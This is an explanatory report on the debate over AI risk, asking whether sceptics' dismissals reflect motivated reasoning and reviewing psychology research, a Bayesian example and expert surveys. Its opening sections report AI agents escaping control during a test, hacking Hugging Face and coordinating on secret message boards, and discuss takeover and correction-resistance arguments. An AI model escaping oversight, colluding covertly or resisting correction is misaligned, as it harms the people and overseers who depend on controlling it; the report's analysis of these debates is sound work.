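# Is dismissing AI risk motivated reasoning? Judging arguments about AI progress and regulation

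## What is in dispute, and who holds which views?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, including injuries to individual users, damage to jobs and schools, criminal attacks aided by AI and, at the extreme, human extinction. People who build or study AI disagree widely about how large these risks are. Those who warn of the risks and those who doubt the warnings also accuse each other of believing what suits them.

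This report uses three loose labels. The concerned think catastrophe from AI is a serious possibility, while sceptics think it is very unlikely. Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster, with few restrictions. Most accelerationists are also sceptics, but some sceptics want a lot of regulation.

The dispute intensified in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts an outside investigation's finding that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on secret message boards. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI developer, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".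 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), according to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, took the opposite view, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

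### Four questions that people run together

The question "Is AI dangerous?" combines at least four questions: how capable AI will become and how soon, how likely it is to do serious harm, whether regulation would reduce that harm, and what downsides regulation would have. Answering one of these does not settle the others.

Researchers have taken many measurements of AI capability. One is the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time, where length means the time skilled people need. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Someone can accept all these measurements and still doubt that superintelligence is near, because the dispute is mostly about what comes next. The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement,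 in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that a laboratory can hand most of its tasks to AI without automating research as a whole, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to delegate. He also argued that even automated research need not mean faster progress.

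Harm is harder to discuss because people mean such different things by it. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes neighbours in suburban New Jersey who asked their representative at the same meeting about data centres that use a lot of resources and about self-improving machines taking over the world. Those fears have different causes and rest on different evidence. People who expect limited AI capabilities also do not necessarily expect little harm. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that the leading companies have no idea how to build superintelligence, but that trying to build it can still do damage.

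Whether regulation would help depends on the kind of regulation. Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage their products cause, to a system in which the government approves AI systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he also told the two companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. So although Sacks calls the fear a panic, he still wants the companies to take more care, and he objects chiefly to the government's involvement.

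Caution about AI can do several kinds of harm. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), call bad government policy the number one threat to start-ups. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), contends that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Caution can also deny people benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. All of these harms could be real whether or not extinction is likely, so an argument that a rule does harm gives no reason to think the risk of extinction is small, though people in debates easily move from the first claim to the second.

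### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect AI to surpass people soon and want the strictest limits. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder). They argue, roughly, that training gives an AI complicated preferences that nobody can predict, rather than the goals its makers intend. These preferences matter little while the AI is weak, but once it is strong enough to resist correction, it pursues them, and humanity dies as a side effect. They add that engineers can test their safety methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

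If that is right, rules that only make development more careful are not enough. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In June, the institute presented a sample treaty for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI explains in *Announcing* (2026) that, of the governance scenarios it had compared, only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm.

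The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, also expect AI to transform the world, but they reject nearly every step of this argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) first dispute the book's analogy between evolution and AI training. The book reasons that training will shape AI as unpredictably as evolution shaped human beings, whom nobody could have foretold from evolution's "goal" of reproduction. The founders reply that evolution acts only on the genome, which holds very little of what a brain comes to contain. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers bit by bit, acts on all of those numbers directly, which should make the result easier to predict. The founders also deny that there is only one try. They see a long middle stretch between a powerless AI and one that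 could take over the world, and they place Microsoft there too, because nobody can simply switch the company off, yet it cannot conquer humanity. Engineers can watch for problems along that stretch and fix them, as they did with cars and planes.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect slower progress than the usual summary of this view, "fast progress and few limits", suggests. In a podcast interview, they put their timelines at 2045 or later, although they then expect the economy to double every year or two. On limits, the essay concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas are a poor guide for public policy. A critic writing for the Cosmos Institute argues that the founders' work also assumes people cannot steer technology at all, and that this premise conveniently frees from blame anyone who speeds up a harmful technology.

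The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the view of AI that the previous two camps share. In a passage from their book *The AI Con*, reprinted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), they call "doomers" and "boosters" "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. Bender and Hanna still want regulation, but focused on the present. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), broadcast in November, Bender asked regulators to attend to "the real harms", and named the environment, labour, education and health care.

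A milder form of the view comes from AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking risks by multiplying the chance of extinction by endless future generations. They point out that even a 1% chance would then outweigh every present concern, including human rights. Their objection leaves open how probable extinction is.

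Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a different view, which they named in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a technology rather than a separate species, and expect its effects to arrive at the speed at which people and organisations change. Those effects could still be large, since electricity and the internet also count as normal in this sense. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Some enthusiasts ignore this delay and some critics treat it as settling the question, while Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could become faster. They favour a broad set of defences against AI's dangers, centred on society's resilience. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the position holds unless some discontinuity such as recursive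 self-improvement occurs, and in September Narayanan named fully autonomous self-improvement as a good target for regulation.

The last group is the companies that build AI quickly and ask for rules. The clearest example is Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing of the most advanced AI. Amodei calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and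 undesirable", because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first and because the benefits are great. The theory behind Anthropic is that a careful company can influence its rivals to adopt better practices. Amodei concedes that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some of the resistance comes from people who want regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race would probably lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the person who is winning that race, Amodei, set its pace.

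### What "optimist" can mean

Writers on all sides speak of AI optimists, but the term has two meanings. It can mean someone who thinks AI will become very powerful, perhaps soon, or someone who believes AI's effects will be good on balance. Yudkowsky and Soares are optimists in the first sense but extremely pessimistic about the outcome. Newport expects far less of the technology but still expects the pursuit of it to cause harm.

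One person can also hold both great hope and great fear about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also warns that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, named both attitudes in the title of a speech he published in *Import AI 431*, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark, 2025).

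The claim that optimists dismiss AI risk means different things depending on who counts as an optimist. If an optimist is someone who expects good outcomes, the claim is close to true by definition, since anyone who expects AI to turn out well already thinks disaster is unlikely. If an optimist is someone who expects powerful AI, the claim is that people who hold this belief also dismiss the risk, which could easily be false.

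### Dismissing a risk and doubting it

Dismissing a risk means setting the claim aside without answering the argument for it, while reasoned doubt identifies what is wrong with the argument in terms that someone else can check. Reasoned doubt can still be mistaken. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* held that AI was not close to threatening humanity, because bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research even at a technician's level. Those reasons now look much weaker. By November 2026, Williams could cite an assessment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. Readers can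 now see where the Brookings commentary went wrong because it rested its case on claims that later evidence could contradict.

Williams's own doubts take account of that record. Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism": the sceptic accepts what present systems can do, but questions whether change will be as fast or as large as the concerned predict. The sceptic also admits that none of the arguments for this position is decisive. On this view, the concerned may well be right about the direction in which AI is heading, so a sceptic still has a good deal to prepare for.

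The Mechanize essay is a mixed case. It answers the book point by point, grants that smaller problems are real, such as chatbots that flatter their users, and warns against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares "by simply calling them religious leaders". But it also calls the book's method more theology than science. That criticism depends on whether the theory is as untestable as the essay claims. One reader replied beneath the essay that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case its absence today proves little. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) shows another way to doubt the same book, by identifying the open questions its conclusion depends on.

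Pure dismissal usually consists of a label for the other side. Examples include Sacks's "panic", Futrelle's "deniers", and "'AI safety' grifters", from the description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Hanna and Bender's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. People who use such labels often make arguments too. Futrelle's article goes through the summer's incidents one by one, and Hanna and Bender's *The AI Con* gives a chapter to the "doomer" story. It is therefore fairer to ask whether a particular remark dismisses a risk than to sort people into dismissers and doubters.

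An accusation of motivated reasoning (letting what one wants to be true shape one's conclusion) can work as a dismissal in the same way, and in autumn 2026 both sides made it. On the concerned side, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, charged that industry insiders and political groups were promoting attacks on those who warn about AI, with "less-than-pure motivations" for persuading the public to leave it unregulated. On the sceptical side, Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), charged that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising their own work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment, and drawing attention away from the damage AI already does.

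## What is motivated reasoning, and how can it be told from honest disagreement?

Johnston's charge against the critics of AI safety and Seymour's charge against its advocates are both claims about other people's thinking. Psychologists have studied such claims for decades, mostly in experiments on health, personality and American party politics. They have good evidence that wishes influence reasoning, but have found it much harder to show that a wish, rather than an honest difference in background beliefs, explains why someone rejects an argument.

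### Kunda's definition

Most later researchers start from the account that the social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and distinguishes two kinds. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal favour the memories, beliefs and rules of inference that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal favour those most likely to support the conclusion they want. Researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where a directional goal dominates, and this report does the same.

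Kunda describes an experiment that shows the effect. Participants expected to play a history quiz either with a man or against him, and all of them first saw him get a perfect score in a sample round. Those who expected to play with him rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him did. Those who expected to play against him also thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student would do better at it, both of which made his score less impressive. The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so the two groups had no reason to differ in what they already believed about him.

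But even the prospective opponents rated him above average. Kunda found this kind of limit throughout the research. People adopt the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know.

Wanting to be accurate sometimes reduces bias. In several experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. But incentives did little to correct errors when people had no better method of reasoning available. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate could even increase bias in people who also wanted to reach a particular conclusion, because someone who fears the consequences of being wrong may work harder to justify the belief they prefer.

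### How a wish gets into an argument

Wanting something to be true can affect what people look for, what they remember and how strictly they judge what they find. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the evidence on all three. People generally prefer news, websites and people that agree with them, and researchers have seen a similar preference among clinical psychologists making diagnoses. But the strength of this preference varies a lot, partly because people also seek out opposing views to argue against them. A sceptic of AI risk who reads everything MIRI publishes may therefore be keeping an open mind or looking for claims to rebut.

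The evidence on memory is weaker. In one study that Kunda cites, participants led to think that introverts do better academically were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts. But a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) found only a small overall tendency to remember welcome information better, and the results differed widely between studies.

The clearest evidence concerns how people judge information once they have it. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described a double standard in which people ask "Can I believe it?" about claims they like and "Must I believe it?" about claims they dislike. A single good reason is enough for them to accept a claim they like, and a single flaw is enough to reject one they dislike. Most predictions about AI have at least one good reason behind them and at least one flaw, so someone who asks the convenient question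 each time can accept or reject nearly any of them.

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Each participant read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. Participants judged the methods of the study that contradicted their view more harshly, citing small samples, unrepresentative samples and missing controls, all of which are legitimate complaints. After reading the mixed evidence, the two camps were further apart than before. Kunda points out that participants who had read only one study moved towards its conclusion whatever their original view, and that they rejected unwelcome evidence only after seeing a list of criticisms.

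People can also choose a convenient comparison. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of someone who judges a politician they dislike by how politicians should behave, and one they like by how other politicians actually behave. Someone can do the same with a self-driving car by comparing it with a perfect driver or an ordinary one, whichever suits their view.

Careful thinkers can also engage in motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect how people view evidence, explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that people's goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this. He says recognizing this is humbling, unless we see it only in people who disagree with us.

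### What motivated reasoning is not

Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that the motivated reasoner believes what they say. An AI executive who talked about extinction to impress investors, without believing in the danger, would be lying. If the executive had come to believe in it because the belief made their work seem important, that would be motivated reasoning. Seymour's phrase "sales pitch" could describe either, and proving each would require different evidence.

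Ignorance is also different from motivated reasoning. Someone may be relaxed about AI agents only because they have never heard of the Hugging Face attack. Two people can also reason well and still disagree because they started from different beliefs or read different newspapers.

Wishful thinking is harder to distinguish from motivated reasoning, and some psychologists use the two terms for much the same thing. It is useful to keep "wishful thinking" for the simplest case, in which someone believes something because it would be nice if it were true, without bothering with reasons. A motivated reasoner has reasons, often good ones, that other people can check.

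Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Someone who dreads an AI catastrophe and sees every minor incident as a step towards it may be showing confirmation bias while hoping to be wrong. Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning often occur together, since most people want their existing beliefs to be true.

Finally, people can reject an argument because they have different values. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, cites an earlier experiment in which participants read that handgun accidents kill fewer than 15 children under six a year, a tiny share of accidental deaths. A supporter of gun control may find this a poor argument because those children matter more to them than the right to own a gun, even if they have no wish to protect their party's position.

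### Two readers and one report

Motivated reasoning is hard to detect because people's wishes usually match their existing beliefs. An accelerationist who hopes that AI is safe generally also thinks that it is, so either the hope or the belief could explain why that person dismisses a warning. Kim borrows a comparison from Lord and colleagues, in which a cancer specialist ignores a news story about a herbal cure. The specialist knows a lot about cancer and the story is probably wrong, so ignoring it does not necessarily mean wanting the cure to fail.

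A small calculation shows how much beliefs alone can affect someone's conclusions. Suppose a news source is either reliable and reports harm only if AI is dangerous, or alarmist and reports harm regardless. Two readers both give the source a 50% chance of being reliable. The undecided reader puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 50%, and the doubtful reader puts it at 5%. The source then reports harm.

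If AI is dangerous, the report was certain to appear, because either kind of source would have published it. If AI is not dangerous, only an alarmist source would have published it, and there was a 50% chance that the source was alarmist. So the report is twice as probable if AI is dangerous. This ratio of two is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly evidence favours a claim. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each reader should multiply their odds by it. The undecided reader's odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. The doubtful reader's odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of 9.5%.

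The readers should also trust the source less. An alarmist source was certain to report harm, but a reliable one would have done so only if AI is dangerous, which the undecided reader thought 50% likely and the doubtful reader 5% likely. The odds that the source is reliable therefore fall from even to 1:2 for the undecided reader and 1:20 for the doubtful one.

| | Chance that AI is dangerous, before | After the report | Chance that the source is reliable, before | After the report |
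|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided reader | 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Doubtful reader | 5% | 9.5% | 50% | about 5% |

The doubtful reader is now almost sure that the source is alarmist. To an onlooker, this reader would seem to be discrediting the source for bringing unwelcome news, but in this example the reader has no motive and has followed the same rule as the undecided reader. The gap between them has also grown from 45 percentage points to 57, so two people moving further apart after seeing the same evidence does not show that either is biased. If the same source reports harm again, neither reader should change their view, because a second report was certain under every possibility still open to them. If the source had reported no harm, both readers would have concluded that AI is safe, since only a reliable source could have reported that.

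After deciding that the source is probably alarmist, the doubtful reader might mistakenly go back and discount the report for that reason. If the reader redoes the calculation with a 5% chance that the source is reliable, the report raises the chance of danger only to 5.2%, instead of 9.5%. This counts the reader's doubts about AI twice, so the report has almost no effect. People can make this mistake without any motive, but making it only with unwelcome reports would be suspicious.

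The calculation also takes the reader's 5% as given. As Hutmacher and colleagues note, weighing new evidence against old beliefs makes sense only if one formed those beliefs sensibly. If the doubtful reader arrived at 5% through years of motivated reasoning, the result will still be biased, even if the arithmetic is perfect. The example therefore shows that the reader responded reasonably to this report, but not that the reader's earlier view was reasonable.

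### The dispute over partisan bias

Psychologists have argued at length about this problem in American politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was almost identical except for which political side it favoured. Some experiments changed the result of a study, as Lord and colleagues had done. Others kept a policy the same but changed which party supported it.

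On average, people judged the information more favourably when it suited their politics. The correlation was 0.245, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship, which is a small to medium effect. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased. The estimated true effect varied widely between studies, from almost nothing to about 0.49, and unpublished studies found an effect only about half as large as published ones. The paper also reports a separate survey of 951 people, in which Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party was much more biased than their own.

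In *False Equivalence*, Jonathan Baron and John Jost (2019) argued that the original researchers had not chosen their topics to compare left and right, and that the topics they chose tended to hide differences between the two. They also argued that it is "perfectly rational" to judge new information by what one already believes. If so, the experiments might show only ordinary Bayesian reasoning, like that of the doubtful reader, rather than bias.

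In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) replied for the team that Baron and Jost had merged two judgments, a person's final view of a claim and their rating of new evidence about it. Bayes' theorem describes how prior beliefs should affect the final view, but not how strong the new evidence is. A person who rated evidence purely by whether it agreed with them could never learn that they were wrong. The team had therefore excluded studies that measured only participants' final opinions and kept those in which participants judged the new information itself.

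This answers part of the objection. The example of the doubtful reader shows that someone can reasonably trust a source less because of what it reports, since a surprising report, including a surprising scientific result, is some evidence of a hidden fault such as carelessness or dishonesty. But some features of a study, such as its sample size, are visible and do not depend on the result, so people have no good reason to call a sample of 200 too small only when they dislike the finding. Lord and colleagues' participants did make complaints of this sort, which are better evidence of bias than a general loss of trust. Such complaints still do not show that the bias comes from a wish, because a strong prior belief could also lead someone to look for faults.

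Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this last point in 2020. In most of the standard experiments, researchers sort people by party or opinion instead of randomly assigning who is motivated to reach a given conclusion. People in different parties also differ in what they know, what they believe and whom they trust, and any of these differences might produce the result. The three therefore argue that the usual designs cannot show how much of the effect is due to motivation. Hutmacher and colleagues, who largely accept the criticism, quote them as adding that it does "not imply that reasoning is unaffected by motivation".

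### Experiments that separate wishes from beliefs

In a 1987 experiment, Kunda tried to separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine, and so had something to lose if the claim was true, found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine as the women. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

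More recently, Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy, and only some of them knew its result. Hutmacher and colleagues report that beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias. The method is promising but incomplete, since people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

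In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) found a neater solution by basing each message on the participant's own beliefs. Participants answered factual questions, such as how many murders per million people there were in the United States in 2016, given that there had been 54 in 2008. For each answer, they gave a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

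Participants had just said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so neither message should have surprised them more or changed their trust in the source. They all started at 50%, like the undecided reader, but Thaler's bad source was wrong in both directions instead of alarmist. Any difference in trust would have to come from something other than participants' prior beliefs about the answer.

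Thaler found that the 897 participants who passed the attention checks and preferred one party trusted a message 9 percentage points more when it suited that party. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics, including climate change, immigration and gun laws, and was larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust was between these two levels. On the political topics, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, because the false messages pushed them further in the direction they were already wrong. A second experiment a year later, with new participants, confirmed the main results.

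Thaler considered several other explanations. The most serious is that some participants took "Fake News" to mean an outlet hostile to their party, which would bring back the problem of the alarmist source. These participants would reasonably distrust unwelcome messages. They should also have changed their guesses more after a welcome message than after an unwelcome one they trusted equally, because they would not expect a hostile outlet to publish good news for their side. Thaler found no clear sign of this among the half of participants who revised their guesses, although the data could not exclude it for everyone. Another explanation is that people's first guesses were hasty and a second look brought out what they really believed. But they spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones, about 15 seconds in each case.

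This is strong evidence that motives affect judgment even when prior beliefs cannot explain the result. But nine points is a moderate effect, and it is an average across hundreds of people, so it cannot show whether a particular person's doubts about AI are motivated.

Kim instead manipulated people's feelings. In two survey experiments with 6,020 participants, Democrats and Republicans read information for or against the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that President Obama signed. Without provocation, both parties moved in the direction of the information, much as unbiased Bayesians would. In one experiment, Kim provoked some participants, chosen at random, by first stirring up hostility towards the other party or by putting insults in the message. These people became less open to unwelcome information and more open to welcome information, and the parties ended up further apart.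 They had learned nothing about health care costs from the provocation, so a difference in knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Words like "denier" and "grifter" may well have a similar effect in arguments about AI, though Kim did not test those.

Motives may also influence people's judgment more when the subject is difficult. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people in Austria, Germany and Britain a news quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. Participants did better when the correct answer suited their views, and the gap was considerably larger than in earlier studies with easier questions. Participants who scored higher on an intelligence test or had more education were better overall at accepting unwelcome facts. But on the science questions, the more educated participants were more likely to let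 their views decide their answers. Cefala and colleagues suggest that something similar might happen to experts, whom they did not study. Their measure compares people with different opinions, so it cannot fully separate what people want to be true from what they honestly believe, and the 2020 criticism applies to it too.

Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that the basic effect is robust ("Quite undoubtedly, motivated reasoning is a thing"), but that its causes remain uncertain. They add that experiments cannot settle every part of the question. Experiments can test how people treat unwelcome evidence, but scholars still disagree about how people ought to treat it. Some think it rational to examine such evidence more closely, provided one's existing views rest on good grounds. Others think people should judge the quality of evidence without regard to whether they agree with it.

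### What would count as evidence of motive

Several things that people treat as signs of motive are weak evidence at best. Distrust of a source, a refusal to budge when the same source repeats itself and a growing gap between two camps can all come from honest reasoning, as the two readers show. A financial or social stake gives someone a possible motive, but does not show that it affected their judgment. Intelligence and expertise do not rule a motive out either. The following observations would tell us more, especially if several of them applied to the same person:

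- They judge the same method differently depending on what it finds. Suppose someone cites a survey of AI researchers when it puts powerful AI decades away, but calls such surveys worthless when the same researchers give high odds of disaster. One can test for this by describing the method first and asking for a verdict before revealing the result.
- They object to plainly visible features of a study, such as its sample size, only when the result is unwelcome.
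- They change their mind less than they said they would. If someone agrees in advance that a certain event would double their estimate of the risk, and the event then happens and the estimate stays put, they need to explain why.
- They trust welcome reports more than unwelcome ones, even when they had said beforehand that both were equally likely.
- Their view changes when their stake in the answer changes, although the evidence has not. A researcher might take a job at an AI company, learn nothing new about the risks and become much less worried. In real life this is hard to establish, because people who change jobs usually do learn things.
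- Their objections keep changing while their confidence stays the same. Someone may simply have several good reasons, so this is telling mainly when they had called an objection decisive, and then lost it without becoming any less sure.
- Their mistakes nearly all favour the same side, across questions that have little to do with each other. If the questions are related, a single wrong assumption could produce the same pattern without any motive.

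## Do people who expect the most from AI discount reports of harm?

Most of the evidence on AI itself comes from surveys, and the answer differs between people who expect AI to become very powerful and people who simply like it. Researchers in the first group tend to worry more about catastrophe than their colleagues do, which is not what one would expect if their reasoning were motivated. In experiments, both admirers and critics of AI more often misread figures about its performance when the figures go against their feelings.

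### Expecting powerful AI and fearing it

The survey closest to this question is small. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

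The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as something closer to an agent, which would develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from AI, were more likely to hold the second view. These are the average ratings that each group gave to four of the statements:

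| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The most worried group was therefore also the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. People in industry, whom critics often suspect of overselling their products, doubted this about as much as academics did.

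However, these averages come from very few people. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh (3.57 is 25 divided by 7), so the group almost certainly had seven members. If one of them had switched from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the 3.57 would have become 3.00. Most of them came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. People usually choose to work on AI safety because they already believe that powerful AI is coming and could be dangerous, so the way Field found these researchers could have produced much of the pattern.

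The industry results look more like support for the charge of motivated reasoning, since people who earn their living from AI were the most likely to call the risks overstated. But they also doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, and someone who expects weaker AI has an honest reason to expect less danger from it. A test for motive would have to compare people in industry with academics who expect equally powerful AI, to see whether the industry group still worried less. Field's sample has only about 14 people from industry, too few for that comparison.

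Field also asked when people wanted AGI, not just when they expected it. Those who wanted it soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (3.4 on average), while those who wanted nobody ever to build it disagreed (1.8). Someone alleging motivated reasoning could cite this correlation, because it links a wish to a convenient belief. But the belief could also lead to the wish, since people who think an off switch will work have less reason to delay AGI, and those who think it will fail have good reason to oppose building it at all.

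### Whether doubters have heard the arguments

Field suggests that scepticism could arise because many experts have not encountered the arguments, rather than from motives or disagreement. Field stresses the example of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it.

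In the detailed results, the 21% are those who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% knew something about the idea, and more had heard of it, because the 63% includes people who recognised the name. Many machine learning experts do know little about this part of the safety literature, but the abstract overstates their ignorance.

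People who were familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be more concerned about AI. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Knowing about instrumental convergence was weakly correlated with being less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (−0.23). Reading about these ideas may not have caused the concern, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

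Field's survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including a measured account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. Field suggests that people may be defensive, but only 87 participants got past this stage, roughly 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of whether studying the subject properly would change someone's mind.

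In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. A researcher who calls the risks overstated may therefore be objecting to the size of the estimates people quote and still want someone to work on the problem.

### Hope for good outcomes alongside fear of the worst

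Larger surveys show that many researchers who are optimistic about outcomes do not rule out disaster. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68% thought that good outcomes from AI more capable than people were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. The views are compatible, since someone can put the chance of a good future at 70% and the chance of extinction at 5%.

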